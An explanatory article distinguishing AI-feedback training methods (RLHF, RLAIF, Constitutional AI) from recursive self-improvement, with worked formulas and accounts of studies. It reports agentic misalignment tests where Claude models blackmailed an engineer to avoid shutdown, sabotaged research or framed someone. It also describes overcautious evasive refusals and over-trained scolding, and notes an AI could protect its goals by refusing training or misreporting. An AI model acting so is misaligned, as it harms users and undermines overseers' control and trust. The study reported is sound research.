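# How AI-feedback training gets misread as recursive self-improvement

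## What AI-feedback training and recursive self-improvement mean

AI-feedback training refers to methods in which an AI model judges, corrects or writes some of the material that developers use to train a model. In recursive self-improvement, or RSI, AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. AI companies have used AI-feedback training for years. Full RSI, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without people, does not exist yet. Both use AI to improve AI, and researchers call both "self-improvement", so readers can easily mistake news of one for news of the other.

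Suppose a company has a chatbot write two answers to each of ten thousand questions. It asks the same chatbot which answer in each pair is better, then trains the chatbot to write more like the answers it preferred. The new version does somewhat better on the company's tests. One person accurately describes this as an AI grading its own answers. A second person says that the AI is training itself, and a third, hearing that, says that the AI is building itself. Each retelling sounds like a paraphrase of the one before, but the last describes a different process. The chatbot wrote and compared the answers, but people chose the questions, wrote the training program, paid for the computers and decided from the test results to keep the new version. Nobody in the example has checked whether the new version is also better at comparing answers, so that a second round of training would help as much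 as the first.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 research papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) attribute much of the confusion to vocabulary. Researchers write of models that self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve. They use the same prefix whether a model rereads a draft and fixes an error or an agent (a model that works in a loop with tools) rewrites its own code. Chen and colleagues regard these as categorically different activities.

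### How developers make a language model

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training the model means adjusting these weights.

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text. It predicts each next word, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is an awkward assistant because it may well follow a question with another question. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

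Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train for qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. People read two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. They can't do this for every answer the model writes in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. Developers then use its scores to train the first model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Even in RLHF, then, one AI system grades another's work. The feedback counts as human because the reward model learned from people's choices.

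Current models are still trained along these lines. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report released with the model in April 2026), Anthropic lists the training data as text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic says the model then went through substantial post-training and fine-tuning to align its behaviour with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The company also pays workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

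AI feedback can enter at any of these stages. Developers can have a model write part of the training text. They can also have it criticise and rewrite its own drafts under written principles, then fine-tune it on the rewritten versions, which is one part of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Or they can replace the people who compare answers with a model, which turns RLHF into reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model in that role is a judge, and the scores or preferences it gives are not guaranteed to be right. A verifier is a check that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

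*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes training with an automatic check. The model writes text that leads to an answer, a separate program tests whether the answer is correct, and training makes the model more likely to write text like that which led to correct answers. Salvaggio credits this technique with several recent gains in code and mathematics.

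Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The question matters for AI feedback because the model that writes the answers, the model that judges them and the model whose weights change can be three different models. In that case, the term "self-improvement" is somewhat misleading, because no single model is improving itself.

### Good, Yudkowsky and the intelligence explosion

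The idea of RSI is much older than language models. In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines. He thought the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

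Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, including machine design, so it doesn't apply to a machine that does only part of the work. The argument also assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design the next machine. According to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis in 2010. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter, the machines keep improving but there is no intelligence explosion.

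The current name, "recursive self-improvement", came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on the subject, traces the name to a 2001 text. Cunningham quotes a 2007 book chapter where Yudkowsky describes a "seed AI" designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

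Yudkowsky argued that an AI's self-improvement could be "recursive" in a way that human progress has not been. People have always used discoveries to make further discoveries, but the brain that makes them has hardly changed in ten thousand years, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries. In a December 2008 blog post, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky concluded that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off) when applied to itself. Yudkowsky thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely.

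### What people mean by the term now

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on its own use of AI that Cunningham dates to June 2026. In the essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A successor can be an entirely new model, so the definition does not require Yudkowsky's program that edits itself, but it does require the AI to do all the design and development. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but by the company's account people still choose which problems matter, which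 results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Clark used the term more flexibly in a newsletter from the same month, which Cunningham quotes. There Clark distinguished "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speedup in the AI labs' productivity. The prosaic version looks like the middle course that Yudkowsky thought improbable, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, because people still do part of the work and the process is not fully recursive.

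Companies do not agree on how much AI involvement counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Associated Press, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported in September that some leading companies count "any feedback from AI on model improvement", while others count only AI that pursues the goal fully autonomously. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of RSI has been going on for a while, because developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described autonomous RSI as AI that designs the next version of the system, then the version after that, faster and faster as people drop out of the work.

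OpenAI has used the term RSI for both the present and the future. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports the company's position that RSI is AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances, while people still set priorities and assess results. OpenAI also says that it does not know how to achieve "full" RSI safely, so only the word "full" distinguishes the future danger from what it already sees. Journalists also define the term differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published a month before Anthropic's essay, applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. Fortune (2026) reserved it for models that design and build the next generation "with little human intervention".

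Taken literally, the loosest of the companies' definitions covers the chatbot that graded its own answers. It probably also covers the reward model in ordinary RLHF, which would mean that recursive self-improvement began years ago.

The loose sense of RSI is still legitimate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately uses a very inclusive definition, which covers cases where people do almost all of the work and cases where they do none, and gains that explode as well as gains that fizzle out. One set of equations can then describe all of these cases, without drawing an artificial line between AI help and autonomy. The mistake is to switch senses partway through an argument. Evidence that AI feedback improved a model supports a claim of RSI only in the loosest sense, while Good's explosion would follow, if at all, from a machine that can do the entire job of design and from sustained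 returns on that work.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues make a different main distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external standard. It converges, and people can measure its progress. For example, a model that practises on a fixed set of arithmetic problems cannot score above 100%. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or machinery used to improve it. It has no fixed external standard, so in principle nothing makes it converge.

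Nearly all of the papers in the survey study the bounded kind. In most of them, an automatic signal guides the improvement and people audit the outcome. This finding deserves some caution because the classification was largely automatic, with one person checking and correcting it. The survey also covers only published research, so it misses much of the work inside the leading companies, where any more advanced loop would probably be.

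Chen and colleagues draw this line in a different place from Anthropic. An AI that built one successor after another with no human help, always to raise the score on the same fixed test, would meet Favaro and Clark's definition but would still be bounded under Chen and colleagues'. A modest experiment in which a model keeps rewriting its own grading rules has a feature of open-ended RSI, even though it comes nowhere near building a successor. The two definitions also classify the chatbot from the opening example differently.

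| Whose definition | What counts as RSI | Does a chatbot that grades its own answers for training count? |
|---|---|---|
| Some companies, as the Associated Press reports | Any AI feedback on model improvement | Yes |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | AI does any share of the work of improving AI, whatever the size of the gains | Probably |
| Clark's "prosaic" sense, in Cunningham | A compounding speedup in the labs' productivity | Only if it speeds up later development |
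| Chen and colleagues | The system also changes its own criteria or means of improvement, with no fixed outside anchor | No, while the company's tests stay fixed and decide |
| Anthropic | An AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | No |

### Five questions to ask of any claim

A single label cannot carry all of this. Five questions get at the differences directly:

1. What changes: an answer, the model's weights, the judge, or the research process that produces models?
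2. Who or what decides that the result is better?
3. Does the improved system carry out the next round of improvement?
4. Do the gains shrink, hold steady or grow from round to round?
5. Which choices do people still make?

How long an improvement lasts depends on what changes. A corrected answer helps one user once, while new weights affect every later conversation, and a new research method can affect every later model. Improvement loops also differ in who decides what counts as an improvement. Chen and colleagues argue that every loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. An answer key, a model's opinion and a panel of experts support that claim to very different degrees.

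A process is recursive if the improved system runs the next round of improvement. If a company trains ten models in a row with the same judge, the process is repeated but not recursive. If each new model becomes the judge for the next, the judging step is recursive, though people may still do everything else.

A closed loop may be fully recursive and still produce little improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of the system, t is time, k is a constant and r expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. When r is below zero, each month brings a smaller gain than the last. At zero, the gains stay the same. Between zero and one, they grow, but capability rises more slowly than an exponential curve. At exactly one, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Above one, capability would become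 infinite at a finite date, so the equation must stop fitting before then. Capability can't follow that last curve if each new generation takes a fixed time, such as six months, however much each generation improves.

People choose the goal, the test and the budget, often before the loop starts, so these choices are easy to overlook. Models can also contribute to such choices. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document of values that Anthropic uses in training, lists "several Claude models" among its contributors.

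A writer using a spell-checker is a good first example. The checker flags words that are not in its dictionary, and the writer corrects them or overrules the checker, as with a character's surname. This changes the text but not the writer or the checker, and the corrected chapter does not correct the next one. Gains shrink fast because a second pass finds little, and once no spelling mistakes remain, no further gain is possible. The writer still chooses the subject, the plot and when to stop. One could say that the document "improves itself with software feedback", but nobody would expect spell-checking to produce a novel.

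Small changes to the case alter the answers. Suppose the checker adds every word the writer accepts to its dictionary. Now the judge changes too, and if the writer accepts a misspelling once, the checker will pass it from then on. Or suppose the writer is a programmer who uses a code-completion tool to write the next version of that tool. The improved tool is used in the next round, so this is real recursion of the kind Thickstun had in mind. Whether development speeds up much depends on how much of the programmer's day went into typing code rather than working out what the tool should do.

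## Constitutional AI: a model revises its answers under written rules

In Constitutional AI, a language model does both the writing and the checking from the spell-checking example, but it checks against written principles instead of a dictionary.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wanted to fix a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistants, which had been trained with RLHF. Those assistants often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request they could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to the crowdworkers (paid online raters), who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions. The researchers wanted an assistant that would still turn down harmful requests but would explain its objections. They also wanted to be able to change the training goals without collecting tens of thousands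 of new human judgments each time.

### From a draft to a training example

The process starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback. Crowdworkers had earlier written thousands of prompts meant to get a model to say something harmful, a practice known as red teaming. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful model recommends a nonexistent app called VeryEasyHack.

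The researchers' program then adds a prewritten instruction to identify ways the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, which notes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program adds a second prewritten instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model writes a new answer that strongly advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. Finally, the program drops the first answer and the critique, and pairs the original question with the revised answer to form one training example.

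Each pair of instructions expresses one principle, and the researchers wrote 16 of them, many quite similar. The program picked one at random for each round of criticism and ran four rounds on every prompt. People had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 in the same style. The 182,831 prompts produced 731,324 revisions. The model sometimes wrote a criticism when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers gave it worked examples.

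Training only on these revisions might have produced an assistant that declined requests well but did other tasks poorly. The researchers therefore had the helpful model answer each of 135,296 ordinary, human-written requests twice. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these answers and the revisions. The helpful model wrote the training examples, but its own weights did not change.

### From a pair of answers to a reward

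The second phase is reinforcement learning. The newly fine-tuned model answers each red-team prompt twice. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle from a second set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The feedback model chooses between the answers, and the program records the probability it assigned to each choice, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one.

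The AI made one comparison per prompt, which gave 182,831 judgments about harm. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human judgments about helpfulness to train a preference model (also called a reward model). The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF, with the preference model scoring the assistant's answers. This stage used about 1.28 million prompts, most of them written by models.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The probabilities it gave were then nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those judgments gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by hand, limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%.

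### What people supplied

The paper's abstract calls the list of principles "the only human oversight". That is roughly true of harm, but people supplied a good deal more:

- the principles themselves, which the researchers chose in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that went with them
- nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts and all of the original helpfulness prompts
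- the helpfulness comparisons, which made up about 43% of the preference model's training data
- the starting model, which had learned to follow instructions from human feedback
- the tests of the finished models, and the decision about when to stop training

The same abstract describes training a harmless assistant "through self-improvement", and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the web page that announced the paper, repeats the phrase. In context, the phrase means only that the assistant became less harmful without any human labels marking which outputs were harmful. The experiment did not test whether the assistant had become better at designing AI systems, or even at judging answers.

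The "self" in "self-improvement" is also used loosely. Bai and colleagues write that "the language model itself" generates the labels, and a few lines later that the labels come from "an independent model". The main experiments used three closely related models. One wrote the revisions, a second learned from them, and a third, usually a pretrained model, compared the second model's answers.

The researchers expected that a later version could do without the human helpfulness labels. They also suggested refreshing the preference model with new feedback as the assistant changed, a step they said AI feedback could "fully automate". That would have been closer to a closed loop, but they left both ideas for future work and wrote that their ultimate goal was not to remove human supervision entirely.

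### Results, and what repeated revision adds

In tests, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and picked the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models. After the first phase alone, the constitutional model was less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model that Anthropic had trained on human judgments of both qualities, and less helpful than either. After the second phase, it was clearly less harmful than all of these, with no great loss of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive.

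This does not quite show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the comparison was uneven. The crowdworkers were told to prefer, between two equally harmless answers, the one that engaged with the question. The human labels used to train the other model came from earlier, when workers just chose the less harmful answer, which probably favoured evasion. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction lowered that model's score. The comparison would have been fairer with human labels collected under the new instruction.

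The gains from repeated revision shrink quickly. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the helpful model answered that it's best to go at a busy time and take small things like gum. The first revision described stealing as unethical and illegal and pointed the reader to food banks. The second critique identified nothing to fix, and the second revision barely differed from the first. The third critique was that the answer should say theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth was that the answer might be too intense for young children, a concern with no basis in the conversation, and the last revision no longer mentioned the law.

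Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern in other samples, where the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones made minor improvements. A preference model trained on human judgments gave each revision a higher harmlessness score than the last, though the researchers warn that high scores are less reliable. The preference model's scores for pure helpfulness fell with each revision.

Too much training in the second phase made the assistant worse. Over-trained versions scolded people who asked harmful questions, or attached the same reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of their answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise hard for it. The preference model still gave these answers high scores, so people had to read them to notice the problem.

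### Is it perpetual motion?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned how the model could end up with more ethics than it had at the start. The result felt to him like "creepy perpetual motion", as if Anthropic had taught an AI ethics by making it write an ethics textbook and then read it.

Alexander answers that a model's knowledge of ethics is separate from its behaviour. GPT-4 could write a decent essay on why racism is bad and still give racist answers. Similarly, Alexander knows that evolution shaped people to have many children, but he would still rather play video games. Constitutional AI connects what the model can already say about ethics to what it does. He compares this to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient who thinks "everyone hates me" learns to check the thought against calmer reasoning. The exercise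 gives the patient no new information, but it helps because one part of the mind is better than the other at judging whether the thought is true.

If this is right, the method stops improving the model once its behavior is as good as its judgment, whereas an intelligence explosion needs each round of improvement to make further improvement possible. Alexander also did not expect the method to help much with controlling a superintelligent AI. An AI that already had goals of its own could protect them by refusing to take part, or by reporting that its answer was already ethical.

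### The latent value hypothesis

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) gives much the same explanation in mathematical form. Its "latent value hypothesis" is that pretraining on internet text leaves a model with internal representations of human values that it does not fully use when it writes. On this account, a constitution's direct questions about harm bring out these representations in the model's judgments, and training on those judgments then leads the model to use the representations more when it writes.

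Young represents the model's internal state while it processes an answer as a point in a high-dimensional space. In that space, *s* is the direction that corresponds to real safety, *w* is the direction of the answers the model tends to write, and *c* is the direction it favours when it judges under the constitution. Training moves the writing direction from *w* to *w* + λ*c*, where λ is larger when developers let the model drift further from its starting point. In the simplest case, a small step of this kind makes the model safer if and only if *c* points at least partly in the same direction as *s*.

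Young works through an example in two dimensions. The untrained model's writing direction has an overlap of 0.10 with safety, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and its judging direction has an overlap of 0.95. One round of training with λ = 1 raises the writing overlap to 0.63. Repeating the calculation with the judging direction unchanged gives 0.78 after a second round and 0.84 after a third. The gains shrink as the writing direction approaches the judging direction, so the writing overlap cannot exceed 0.95 however many rounds are run.

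A second limit is that the model's internal states may not capture everything that makes an answer harmful. Young uses a number ρ, from 0 to 1, to measure how much they capture. Even the best possible constitution leaves a shortfall of at least (1 − ρ)σ/√π, where σ is how widely answers vary in true safety. A larger model may have a higher ρ and so a higher ceiling, but in Young's account more rounds of the same training do not raise ρ.

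Under the same mathematics, training makes the model worse if the constitution draws out a direction that points away from safety. In the example, a bad constitution moves the overlap from 0.10 to −0.40. Young suggests that innocent-sounding rules about being "authentic" or "not preachy" could do this. If the newly trained model then judges the next round, its judging direction may also shift, so that repeated training drifts, possibly towards harm.

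### How well the explanations hold up

Both accounts predict that a model should be able to recognise harmful answers before anyone trains it to avoid giving them. Bai and colleagues had tested something close to this by giving pretrained models 438 pairs of answers and asking which was more helpful, honest and harmless. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned step by step, and the largest came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

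Another of their findings fits Young better than Alexander's comparison with therapy. Therapy is supposed to work because the patient's second thoughts are more accurate than the first. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its answers still improved with revision. When the researchers skipped the critique and just asked for a less harmful answer, large models did about as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from the request itself.

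Young's claim that "no new information enters the system" is too strong for the 2022 experiment, where people supplied rules, examples, prompts and a large set of helpfulness labels. The theory is also hard to test in advance. It can't be used to predict which direction a constitution's wording will draw out, so in practice a constitution can be judged only by whether the trained model behaves better. Young ran no new experiments and says that real values are probably not as linear as the model assumes. The mathematics works for qualities where more is always better, but fails for those with a right amount, such as formality. Over-trained assistants that scold and reassure everybody seem to have too much of a quality like this.

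### A replication on a small model

Bai and colleagues got their main results from a model with 52 billion weights. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on Meta's open model Llama 3-8B, which has about 8 billion. Zhang used red-team prompts and principles that Anthropic had released, and fine-tuned the model on 10,000 revised conversations and then on 5,000 comparisons judged by an AI.

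The safety gain carried over. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. But the average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point.

The trained model also got stuck repeating itself. It would finish an answer, wish the user a great day, offer further help, and wish them a great day again, over and over. Zhang traced this to the first phase, where the model learned repetition from its own revisions, many of which ended in strings of repeated emojis. Zhang calls this model collapse, though it happened after a single pass through the method, not many generations of training.

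Zhang concludes that self-improvement is "an emergent property" that appears only in larger models. A single run on one small model can't establish that, and stray emojis are a rather mundane cause. Unlike the original, the experiment also used GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, as the judge in the second phase. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than Llama's, and that part would not be self-improvement.

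In Zhang's follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, another OpenAI model removed emojis and repeated sentences from the training data before each phase. Training then ran smoothly, but Zhang reported no new scores for safety, helpfulness or repetition, so it is unclear whether the cleaning fixed the fault. If it did, the fix came from a separate model, not the one being trained.

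### Claude's constitution as a source of training data

Anthropic has kept the method but changed it a great deal. *Living constitutions* (2026) puts the 2022 constitution at fewer than 350 words and finds that Anthropic has used Constitutional AI for every Claude model since. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 runs to about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and explains the company's reasons at length, where the earlier one listed standalone principles. Anthropic was already training Claude on this kind of document before then. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its own values, which Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed was part of the model's training.

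Claude now uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data. Anthropic lists material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. All of these can help train future versions of Claude. Researchers can also use one model for every step, as in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), where Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored the text for the training corpus.

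*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how this works. It addresses a failure called agentic misalignment. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations.

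A quite different set of examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked much better. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated difficult situations from them, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted the user's message, improved it, and wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section more closely. Most of the benefit came from this last step, which closely resembles the revision step of 2022. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of trials without it, compared with 1% with it.

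This is good evidence for Alexander and Young's view, perhaps better than anything in the original paper. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail, but when given the constitution, it could write good advice, and training the same model on that advice largely stopped the blackmail.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers describe the constitution as new knowledge that they want to teach, so the explanation that training draws out what a model already has can't account for this part.

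Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training, and its blackmail rate fell close to zero, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

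### The five questions

The 2022 experiment and Anthropic's current practice differ most on the third question. In 2022, the model from the first phase wrote the answers for the second, and the process ended after that. Now one generation of Claude writes and ranks training material for later ones, so part of the work is recursive. Improvement may also carry over a little, because Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to do in one pass some of what Sonnet 4 needed two passes to do.

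This training improves a model's conduct but does not bring a matching gain in its ability to devise training methods. People worked out how to produce the advice data and ran the tests that showed which step mattered. They also chose Sonnet 4 to write the data instead of Opus 4, the larger model in the same family, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

| Question | The 2022 experiment | Claude's training in 2026 |
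|---|---|---|
| What changes? | An assistant's weights, so that it gives less harmful answers | The weights of later Claude models, so that they follow the constitution more closely |
| Who or what decides that the result is better? | A feedback model during training, crowdworkers afterwards | Claude ranks and rewrites answers; researchers compare the trained models on tests |
| Does the improved system carry out the next round? | Only in part, and there are just two phases | In part: Claude writes data for its successors |
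| Do the gains shrink? | Yes, sharply after the first revision, and over-training does harm | Unclear: the experiments compare sets of training data, not successive generations |
| Which choices do people still make? | The principles, many of the prompts, the helpfulness labels, the starting model and when to stop | The final text of the constitution, the recipe for the data, which Claude writes it and which tests count |

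## AI judges as the source of reward

The second phase of Constitutional AI was a form of RLAIF, but RLAIF does not need a constitution. Developers can ask a model which of two summaries is better and train on its choice. The mathematics comes from RLHF and hardly changes when an AI does the judging.

### From a preference to a reward

Suppose the request is to summarise an online post by someone whose mother is angry about a computer they bought. Summary *a* gives the price and the mother's objection, while summary *b* leaves out both. A judge prefers *a*, so developers want a reward model that gives *a* the higher score.

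Write r(x, y) for the score the reward model gives to answer y when the request is x. The usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the judge prefers *a*:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as *a* pulls ahead. Developers then adjust the reward model's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

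Loss = −E[log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))]

Here E is the average over all comparisons in the training data, *a* is the answer the judge preferred in each comparison, and log is the natural logarithm.

If the reward model scores *a* at 1.2 and *b* at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the judge prefers *a* is 69%. The judge did prefer *a*, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the judge preferred *b*, which had a predicted probability of 31%, the loss would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, so it widens the gap when the judge prefers *a* and would narrow it if the judge preferred *b*.

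The formula is the same whether the judge is a person or an AI. An AI judge can also report how sure it is. If it is 60% sure that *a* is better, developers weight the two losses by 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 1.17 = 0.69. That total is smallest at a gap of 0.41, where σ is 60%, so training now narrows the gap a little. A human choice is the special case where the weights are 1 and 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, defines RLAIF by a single change, replacing a person's probability of preferring *a* with an AI's.

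Developers then train the language model itself. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability in the starting model. Training adjusts π to maximise

J = E[(1 − β) r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

E is now the average over requests and over the answers the model in training writes to them. The first term rewards high scores. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and its average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

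With β at 0.05, an answer that scores 1.2 and has become 20 times likelier since the start of training contributes 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 × log 20, or 0.99. A strange answer might score slightly higher, at 1.25, but if it has become a million times likelier, it contributes only 0.50. Without the penalty, training would favour the strange answer. This step is also the same whether the scores ultimately come from people or from an AI.

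### Google's test of AI labels against human labels

The formulas don't show whether AI labels are as good as human ones. Neither does the experiment by Bai and colleagues, because it mixed the two. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained otherwise similar models on each kind of label. They used PaLM 2, a model family now long out of date, with the largest version as the judge and the smallest as the model being trained.

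The judge received instructions, a Reddit post, two numbered summaries and the words "Preferred Summary=". The researchers read off the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as its next word. They did this with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results. They used similar prompts for helpful conversation and harmless conversation. People then rated the finished models.

| Human raters' verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
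|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, the one trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer ones, so the researchers estimated the win rates at equal length. By that estimate, more than half of the summarising advantage over the starting model came from length, for AI and human labels alike.

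Lee and colleagues estimate that it costs $0.06 for an AI to compare two responses and $0.67 for a human to do so. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers judging the pair in both orders. The human figure assumes that a worker reads about 304 words. Neither includes the cost of setting up the work or training the workers.

The AI judge agreed with people on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with agreement between people, which was 73–77% on the same dataset. The comparison probably favors the AI, because the researchers had kept only the pairs where the human rater was very confident.

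The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On summarisation, they were right 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for those trained on human labels, yet the final models performed about equally well. In another test, a short prompt for the judge produced a more accurate reward model than a detailed prompt that asked for reasons, but people preferred summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. A reward model's accuracy on a test set is evidently a poor guide to how good a model it will help to train.

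### A judge no bigger than the model it trains

So far, a large model has been teaching a small one, which hardly counts as self-improvement. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarising experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. That judge agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, or 59% after the length correction. A weak judge can still be useful if its errors partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons.

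The researchers didn't call this strict self-improvement, because the judge and the starting model had received different fine-tuning. They reserved that description for one experiment on helpful conversation, where the two were exactly the same model. They also left out the reward model. Instead, the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

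The case is strict in that no larger model helped, but training updated only the copy that wrote the answers. The judge stayed fixed, so the improved model never judged a later round.

Later work has mostly built on the finding that AI labels are good enough to use. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers extended AI judges from choosing the better of two answers to testing models, and more recently to scoring answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria) in subjects where no program can check the answer. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones, but the 2026 statistical review describes newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees about recovering human preferences.

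### How AI judges go wrong

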